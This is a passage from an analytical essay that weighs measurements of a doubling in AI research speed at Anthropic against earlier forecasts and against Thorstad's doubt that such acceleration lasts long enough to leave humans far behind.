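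Lambert's expectation that friction would hold back the gains also looks weaker for now. He predicted a fast year, but METR found no strong sign of the waste and duplication that should have been growing by then. Even people who took the loop seriously had expected smaller gains. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. In a 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median forecaster with a strong record gave 8%. A doubling at one company by 2026 doesn't fulfil that forecast, but it makes the low estimates look too cautious.

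These measurements barely weaken Thorstad's main doubt, which is whether progress would keep speeding up for long enough to leave humans far behind. He never denied that it could speed up. He would expect to see evidence like one year at double speed whether or not the acceleration lasted, just as population growth looked explosive in 1960 but later slowed. Answering his doubt would require Anthropic's pace to keep rising after the easy gains were gone.

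The measurements also can't show what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, because Anthropic kept adding chips throughout. They reveal little about general superintelligence either. METR measured well-specified tasks, and a company could progress twice as fast on those for years while its models improved at the old rate in management or medicine. A version of AECI built from slower, messier work would be a better test, but nobody has published one.
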